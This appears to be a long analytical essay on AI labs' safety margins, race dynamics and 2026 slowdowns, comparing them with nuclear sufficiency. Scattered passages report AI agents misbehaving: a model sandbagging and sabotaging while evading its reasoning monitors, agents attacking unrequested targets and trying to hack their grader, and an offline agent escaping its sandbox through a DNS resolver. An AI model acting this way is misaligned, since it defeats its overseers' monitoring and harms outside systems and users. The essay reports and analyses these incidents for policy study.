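The reasoning behind the provision works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents little. But the chance that a rival's model might escape human control doesn't make an escape by OpenAI's model any less harmful. Google DeepMind seems to recognise the difference. It considers what other public models can do when it judges the risk of misuse, but doesn't list this as a factor for models that could automate AI research. It does compare its security with that of similar models in both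 cases. OpenAI's provision covers all of its categories, including AI self-improvement.

Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The promise was still in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In the 2026 policy, Anthropic described the reason as a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

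Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So by its own account, it weakened the promise because of competition it expected, before that competition had forced it to choose.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals.

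Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It then has to wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such an argument. Anthropic then has to match their safeguards.

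If a careless rival is instead two months behind, neither commitment applies and Anthropic may continue, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If it justifies continuing largely by the risks that other developers pose anyway, its board and a separate trust must approve the decision. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Anthropic can therefore keep scaling without an adequate margin, as long as it is open about this.

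A lab with rules like these has to look at its rivals to know how safe it needs to be. Nuclear sufficiency is almost the reverse, because a state with a secure second-strike force knows it has enough weapons without counting its rival's missiles.

### How much margin the labs have

Measuring a safety margin requires knowing how much risk a model poses and how much is acceptable. None of the three frameworks puts a number on acceptable risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic objected that OpenAI's version is also unclear about how much assurance the company needs, and so isn't much of a commitment.

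In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) contrast this with nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the Manhattan Project, recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought experts should estimate the risks and a democratic society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, and use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards.

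They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI and regard talk of existential risk as speculative, so they would disagree with Mowshowitz about what the labs should fear. But their objection applies to any kind of risk. The Michael Dukakis Institute made a similar point about Astra, noting that OpenAI both set the "Critical" threshold and does the assessing. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the company still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

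The labs can reasonably argue that their released models pose little risk. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendations it makes for the whole industry on known chemical and biological weapons and on sabotage by misaligned models, though it doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the layers of protection the company relies on. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests and monitors them when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them.

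In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate alone is not very reassuring, because if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. If a second layer of protection stopped 95% of the attempts that got through (an invented figure), that chance would fall to about 3%.

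This calculation assumes that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. But Astra is also harder to monitor, because it has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage. A model that wanted to misbehave might therefore get past several layers at once. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors.

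The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in July 2026 exposed a weakness in OpenAI's research environment. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into other companies' systems. Amodei writes that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

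OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but those safeguards do little to reduce the risk from models that a lab is still training and testing. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools and had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous.

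After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, extended its monitoring and, in November, began letting outside assessors work inside the company. It also built a test based on the incident. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This is an improvement, but the test covers a known failure, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

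Anthropic's threshold for automated research gives another reason to doubt that the margin is adequate. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 filing that it had met this threshold. One way to meet it is to observe or expect two years of AI progress, at the earlier rate, in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If computing power and algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, their combined effect would be ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

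Amodei had already warned in September that AI's growing role in building its successors, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control these systems. The policy gives outsiders some chance to check. Anthropic may redact details such as its training methods from a public risk report. But if the report covers a model past this threshold and the redactions remove something important, outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly.

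For models at this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing them, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Its plans for its own models are less definite. It promises ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development and systematic alignment tests, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced. By meeting the threshold, Anthropic has reached a point where it thinks much stronger protection is necessary but has not promised to provide it, although this doesn't prove that its models are dangerous.

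### Why a safety margin expires

The model in the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the acceptable limit is 1 in 1,000. If each new model triples the risk, the next three will have chances of 3, 9 and 27 in 10,000, and the third will exceed the limit. With a new model every four months, the margin would be gone within a year. If safeguards improved enough each time to halve the new model's risk, the risk would rise by half with each model instead of tripling, and the margin would last about two years. If AI-assisted research then doubled the pace of new models, the margin would again last about one year.

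The security that had been enough for OpenAI's Sol was not enough for Astra. OpenAI had rated Sol's cyber capability High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of tests led the company to conclude that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI then paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

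Tests also become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws, so the test could no longer measure the limit of Astra's ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, and built a new version from 20 more recent flaws.

A lab could try to leave a large enough buffer for the next model. Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold buffer in its testing, but the company replaced this with more general requirements in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to predict exactly how large the buffer needed to be. Google DeepMind may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer.

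The safety margin can shrink even if the model stays the same, because people keep finding better tools for it and better ways to use it. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Missile submarines can stay useful for decades. The US Navy commissioned its first Ohio-class submarine in 1981 and still relies on the class. A rival could learn to find these submarines, but the Navy doesn't make the old ones easier to find by building new ones. A lab's safety margin depends much more on what the lab itself does next. If it stopped scaling, the safeguards on its current model would probably stay adequate for some time, as long as it fixed weaknesses when people found them. If it trains a more capable model, it can reuse many of its safeguards, but it has to show that they also work on the new model, which may be better at getting around them.

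## Whether a safety margin removes the fear of being outpaced

Even if a lab's leaders knew they had reached an adequate safety margin, they would still fear being outpaced, because the margin doesn't protect them from their rivals. By contrast, a government whose missile submarines are safe can relax, because a rival could double its arsenal without changing much.

### What each margin protects against

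A second-strike force directly addresses a state's fear of attack by a rival. A lab that fears being outpaced is worried about a rival's better model, but its safety margin applies only to its own model. If the lab proves that its model is very unlikely to cause a disaster, the rival's model is still as good as before, and the lab stands to lose just as much.

The risk of disaster gives a lab a reason to go slowly, perhaps its only strong one. A safety margin reduces that risk but leaves the fear of being outpaced as strong as before, so the lab has less reason to hold back.

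The nearest nuclear equivalent of a lab's safety margin is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a warhead from detonating unless somebody enters a secret code. These locks make an accident or an unauthorised launch less likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races for risky technologies, uses them as an example of a trade-off between safety and military capability. A state with perfect locks is no better protected from a first strike, and it may be slower to retaliate.

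In Jervis's games, a second-strike force raises the payoff for holding back while the rival races. A safety margin mostly raises the payoffs for racing, because those payoffs include the chance of disaster. In the game from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, suppose the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 5% for both sides. The payoff for holding back while the rival builds rises from −26 to −14, since the rival's AI is safer too. But the payoff for building alongside the rival rises more, from −18 to −4.5. Holding back when the rival builds is therefore 9.5 points worse than building, up from 8.

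In general, this loss is (1 − *q*)*W*, where *q* is the chance of disaster and *W* is the value of winning. It rises as AI gets safer because the winner is more likely to survive and enjoy the win. The same change turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

This also weakens the argument that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman base that argument on three dangers, and better safeguards reduce only one of them, loss of control. The other two, war and the concentration of power, might still make joint restraint attractive to governments. Companies have less reason to worry about a rival bombing their data centres, so a safety margin would remove more of their reason to hold back.

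### A worked example

Suppose a lab has a 40% chance of leading the field next year with the model it already has, and a 55% chance if it builds the next one. Leading is worth 100 to the lab, so the increase in its chance is worth 15. But the lab also expects to lose 20 on average from harm the new model does, through lawsuits, lost trust and a small chance of disaster. The net value of building is −5, so the lab waits.

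Then the lab's researchers develop safeguards that cut the expected harm to 2. The net value rises to +13 and the lab goes ahead, though its fear of its rivals has not changed.

The lab changes its mind and builds the model when the expected harm drops below 15. If the harm had already been only 10, the lab would have built it anyway, and the safeguards would have made the model safer. So safety work speeds up only the labs that were holding back out of caution. If every lab is already going as fast as it can, this objection to safety work doesn't apply.

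Now suppose a second lab is in the same position and gets the same safeguards. Each can gain 15 points by building, and each loses 15 if the other builds. If both build, their chances return to 40%, but each bears an expected harm of 2, so both end up with 38 instead of the 40 they would have had by waiting. The safeguards have created a prisoner's dilemma, because when the expected harm was 20, neither lab would have built, even if it expected the other to.

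The fear itself would weaken only if leading were worth less than 100, or if the new model made less than a 15-point difference.

### Could safety make a lab less afraid of its rivals?

A safer lab may win customers and the trust of regulators, which might let it keep its position without having the most capable model. In the example, suppose a reputation for safety raises the lab's chance of leading with its old model from 40% to 54%, while its chance with the new model stays at 55%. Building then brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, so the lab waits. But if the reputation helps the lab equally with either model, the new model still adds 15 points and the lab builds. The lab therefore waits only if customers treat safety as a nearly complete substitute for capability.

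*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that drug companies compete intensely and are under pressure to get to market quickly, but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators require extensive testing before a drug goes on sale, and doctors and patients strongly prefer drugs with a proven safety record. AI customers, however, find it hard to judge safety and may care more about performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how an AI company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

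A regulator that kept unsafe models off the market would give a safe lab some protection, because a reckless rival could not profit from its lead. The safe lab would still fear a rival whose model was safe and better.

The other hopeful possibility is that a lab's safety methods spread. A lab that fears a rival's accidents values leading partly because it keeps a careless rival from doing so. Suppose this accounts for 80 of the 100 points that leading is worth, and building a model raises the lab's chance of leading by 15 percentage points. The expected gain of 15 points exceeds the model's expected harm of 5, so the lab builds. If the lab then publishes its methods and the rival adopts them, suppose the 80 points shrink to 8. Leading is now worth 28 points, and the better chance of leading is worth 4.2, which is less than the expected harm, so the lab waits.

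In this case safety work has the opposite effect, and the lab slows down because its rival has become safer. If the lab had kept the methods to itself, it would have been the safer of the two and had more reason to race. The reversal also depends on why the lab wanted to lead. If only 20 of the 100 points came from fear of accidents, the same methods would cut the value of leading to 82, and the lab would still build.

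### Using a lead to buy safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

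If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At any higher level, the second team would do better by overtaking. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win, but almost 0.4 if it cuts its own safety to just under 0.4 and wins, so it overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.4. The second team then gets 0.2 by losing and slightly less than 0.2 by overtaking, so it lets the leader win.

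If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%.

In this game, a lead lets a team take more precautions, which supports the common argument that a cautious lab should stay ahead so that it can be careful. But Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, and some team always builds the AI. No team can decide to scale more slowly or to stop, so the game can't show whether a lab with a large safety margin would do either.

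In other models, safety precautions slow a team down. Teams in *To regulate or not* (2019) either follow precautions or ignore them, and ignoring them gives a first-mover advantage. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), sets a careful team's speed at 1 and a careless team's speed higher. At a speed of 1.5, a careless team finishes in 20 months what takes a careful one 30. Building up a safety margin would then increase a lab's fear of being outpaced. *To regulate or not* also considers when skipping precautions would be better for society because the benefits of arriving sooner exceed the risk. Similarly, a lab that scales faster because its models really are safe isn't necessarily doing anything wrong.

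### Spending safety on speed

Safer technology can create a problem if labs respond by taking bigger risks with it. Stafford and colleagues model this for two states competing for a decisive advantage. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge improves over time, and at the highest of three knowledge levels the technology is perfectly safe.

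In their low-enmity example, losing is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. When the risk is between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above about 20%, both can hold back while one is ahead, and if they draw level they deploy only the weaker version. (These are the safest of the possible equilibria. The states might also fail to coordinate on them.)

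Suppose safety research cuts the risk from 25% to 15%. With the other numbers in the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%, because states that would have waited now deploy their most powerful technology.

Safety research is less likely to backfire in this way when enmity is high, since the states may already be deploying the most dangerous version, in which case the research can only help. Companies probably mind losing to each other less than hostile governments do, so the result is more worrying for them. They also face a similar choice between a powerful model and a weaker one they understand better. But competition between AI companies may never have a single winner, and no lab expects to learn enough that nothing can go wrong. Stafford and colleagues report largely similar results when they remove the perfectly safe level from their game.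 Knowledge also grows at a fixed rate in the game, whatever the states do, so the result is about when to deploy a technology and has little bearing on how fast to develop it.

They also find that a state that is behind can be more dangerous than two states that are level, if it hates losing and has a decent chance of winning by cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports something similar in people. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The players weren't running companies, but the result is some evidence that fear of being outpaced directly affects decisions about safety.

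Related work studies the trade-off between safety and performance directly. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modeled competitors that divide their spending between the two, and studied how the price of computing power affects the division. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, asks users of its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* to imagine a breakthrough that makes many AI systems, but not all, act according to human values with little loss of performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

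Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast three labs develop AI. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The table compares outcomes under different conditions.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
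|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 75% |
| **They race, and safety research is a quarter more productive** | 61% | 66% |
| **They race, and each must spend 25% on safety instead of 5%** | 75% | 54% |
| **One rule sets the same pace for all three** | 0.06% | 6% |

If the labs had kept to their old pace, the more productive safety research would have cut the chance of catastrophe to 63%. Instead, they sped up, which cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain across the improvements Gan tried. The research still made everyone safer overall.

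The reason is the same mismatch as before. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than a threshold Gan calls the hurdle. With *N* labs, the hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly rate at which a lab discounts the future, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves its odds of winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule it is 0.25%, because no lab gains a head start when all of them slow down together.

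Better safety changes how much danger a month of delay removes, but not the 7.5% that comes from the contest. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 agreement, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects that it will not slow the labs.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The calculation also can't separate a lab's fear of losing from its hope of winning, because the prize represents both.

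In this model, two labs would spend 11% of their computing power on capability, three would spend 50%, and four would spend 95%, the most they could. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. So labs may keep scaling whether or not their safety margin is adequate.

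In one of the newest models, labs can respond to a safety improvement by taking so much more risk that disaster becomes more likely than before. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, rises as they go further. A firm keeps going whatever its rival does while the risk is low, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

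In one example, two evenly matched firms gain 0.8 in proportional profit from each further unit of technology, so they may keep going until the hazard also reaches 0.8. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit, they stop at a technology level of about 3.5. If safety research halves the hazard at every level, they can go on to about 5.2 before the hazard reaches 0.8. If they go that far in each case, the chance of a disaster along the way rises from about 78% to 83%, because they pass through all the same hazard levels as before, plus those between 0.1 and 0.2.

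Competition isn't the only reason firms go so far. With the original hazard, a firm whose rival never started would still continue to a level of about 1.9. This fits the view that labs would scale for gain even without rivals, though not as far. But Fudenberg and Koh don't account for the fact that labs can restart after a pause, or that using a model can be dangerous as well as developing one.

### When safety research makes waiting worthwhile

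Safety research can also slow a race, if it gives labs something to wait for. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed, pause and restart at any time. Safety research raises the threshold below which AI is completely safe, at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. Above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

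Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing breaks down and the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but endless racing can't. Between these values, the firms may pace or race depending on what each expects the other to do, much as in an assurance game.

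With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research moving at half the firms' top speed, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that trust each other can pace themselves. If better safeguards cut the hazard to 0.4, they can't, even with complete trust. But if safety research speeds up to 70% of their top speed, the cut-offs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and the firms can pace themselves again at a hazard of 0.4, because a firm gains less from racing when safety research moves closer to its top speed.

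Safeguards that make going beyond the threshold less dangerous encourage racing, while research that raises the threshold faster encourages pacing. Gan's results are similar. If safety research produced nothing, a delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and labs wouldn't slow down even under a common rule. As safety research improves, waiting becomes more valuable at first, then less valuable because less danger remains to remove.

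Even the pacing firms use up their safety margin. If they start below the threshold, they advance at full speed until they reach it, and only then slow to the speed of safety research. A state with enough submarines, by contrast, can leave its extra ones in port.

Whether real labs could pace themselves this way depends partly on how much safety research they can do without building more capable models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the threshold keeps rising during a pause. If most safety research needs the newest models, a pause achieves much less. Labs would also need to agree roughly on where the threshold is, which is hard when none can reliably measure its own margin.

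Pacing also gets harder when firms can hide what they have built. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races for six months while its rival keeps to the slower pace gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before the rival can react.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about openness. In their model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn from the range 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% when everyone does. The teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Labs compete for years and can react to their rivals, so the more recent result is a better guide to their situation.

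## What labs did when they led, were alarmed, or called for a slowdown

Frontier labs have had several chances to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back a model while they were ahead, OpenAI has stopped training after an accident, and in September 2026 the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace. The explanations for scaling predict different behavior in these situations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
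|---|---|---|
| **Fear of being outpaced** | A lab eases off when its lead is secure or its rivals verifiably slow | The lab keeps up its pace anyway |
| **Gain** | A lab presses on either way, as long as the next model pays | The lab slows although the next model would have paid |
| **Momentum** | A lab's spending follows the contracts it has already signed | The lab leaves computers idle that it has to pay for |

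All three are consistent with caution, since any lab may pause for a while if its own model alarms it. A pause is therefore evidence about how a lab sees its rivals only if those rivals affected when the pause began or ended. A lab that keeps a finished model off the market but trains the next one at full speed is still scaling.

### Restraint from labs that were ahead

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The company used the model for safety research but did not release it, because it did not want to speed up progress across the industry. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

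OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day. It had finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing it and making it safer. According to GPT-4's system card, OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the release might affect competition. They predicted that the release would speed up competition less if OpenAI waited another six months, but OpenAI went ahead. During the seven months of testing, OpenAI had also released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that it did so partly because some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first.

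Anthropic's decision fits the fear explanation fairly well, since the company held back while that might keep others calm and stopped holding back once a rival had moved. But it kept scaling. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company that believed this had reason to fear coming second, but the claim was also a good way to raise money.

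In the next big case, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The research group Epoch AI later judged that the model's ability to exploit such flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. That estimate covers only one ability and doesn't show that the model was ahead of every rival, but few labs have had a clearer lead.

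The restriction lasted nine weeks. According to Axios, no frontier lab had openly asked for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide until Anthropic did so on June 4. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The launch was consistent with the call for coordination, because Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company would achieve little. Lawfare reports that three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not restored until July 1. Because Anthropic had no choice, the withdrawal is not evidence about its motives.

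A simple version of the gain explanation doesn't easily account for the nine weeks before the launch, when Anthropic gave up sales. But it probably gave up less than it seems, because it was already short of computing power to serve its customers and the restricted release brought it a great deal of attention.

Under the fear explanation, Anthropic should have trained its next models more slowly that spring if its lead made it feel safe. Yet later measurements suggest that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. One could fairly reply that the lead was never secure, but a lab that expects AI to speed up research may not think any lead is secure, which makes the prediction hard to test.

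### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' account of the labs' dilemma. The pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. It covered some of the company's training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety. On August 18 the company announced improvements to the closed environments in which it tests unreleased models. It was still slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

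Despite the improvements, on September 20 an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that the company had also stopped running its most capable models.

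OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It did not announce this until October 23. By then it had tightened security and cut off internet access during frontier training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted internal use of its models and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI may have continued pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, throughout the pause.

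The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or a third of the ten weeks between July 20, when OpenAI discovered the first attack, and October 1. OpenAI stopped without waiting for anyone else, so the claim in the employees' petition that no single lab can risk slowing down is too strong for a pause of a few weeks. A lab that stops for two weeks loses at most two weeks of its lead, and OpenAI still released one of the two highest-ranked models in the world that November.

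Both pauses began with an accident and ended when OpenAI judged that its own systems were secure enough, as one would expect from its safety framework. Neither depended on what rivals were doing. OpenAI also had reasons to stop that had little to do with long-term safety. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked government websites in the United States and Australia and leaked ChatGPT users' private images, so another incident could have been very expensive.

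Rivals may have affected how long the pauses lasted. The second pause was shorter than the first, even though it followed evidence that the first repairs had failed. Competition could explain the difference, but so could the narrower problem OpenAI had to fix the second time.

### Nine hours on September 12

Four lab leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, September 12, 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his essay on pacing at 10 a.m. New York time. An hour later Musk, who now runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but had not joined the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

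The labs were under political pressure at the time. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were asking the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A lab could endorse pacing for this reason, whatever its reasons for scaling.

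David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

Sacks's dare is of limited use as a test of motive, because a frightened lab and a greedy one would both refuse to slow down alone. A sincere lab could also refuse because of his first objection. Amodei had accepted part of that objection in his essay, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. By that rule, if the lead were six months, American labs could slow down by at most six months in total.

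Altman went further than Amodei in one respect, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The article lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump as the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 looked like the most expensive step of the weekend. Altman told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Investors were valuing OpenAI at more than $1 trillion, and a lab interested only in gain might not have made this choice. But OpenAI only postponed the sale, and it did not promise to train any less in the meantime. It could still raise money privately, and it did not have to publish accounts like those Anthropic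 filed that autumn. Anthropic, whose chief executive had started the discussion, continued with its own offering.

### What the labs released afterwards

Releases did not slow down after Amodei's essay. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 about two weeks later, around the end of September. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was open only to selected users, took first place in the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held first place by November 17. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, its fourth model in seven weeks. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, which anyone can download.

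However, most of the training behind these models probably took place before September 12. The LessWrong user gw gives three to four months as the usual outside estimate for a lab's largest training runs (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*). With another month for testing, a model that began training on September 12 would reach customers between mid-January and mid-February 2027. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, on September 8, and gw guesses that either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining had found it. If so, OpenAI had finished that pretraining before any of the four leaders spoke.

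The labs could still have held these models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Each new release puts pressure on the other labs and earns money for the next model, so releasing them is some evidence that the declarations changed little. The evidence would be stronger if the declarations had been about products, because Amodei's main concern was how fast AI was helping to build better AI inside the labs, and a company could slow that down while still selling models it had already trained.

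### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence on what was happening inside a lab comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic.

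METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had about doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It is unclear how far this applies to messier work.

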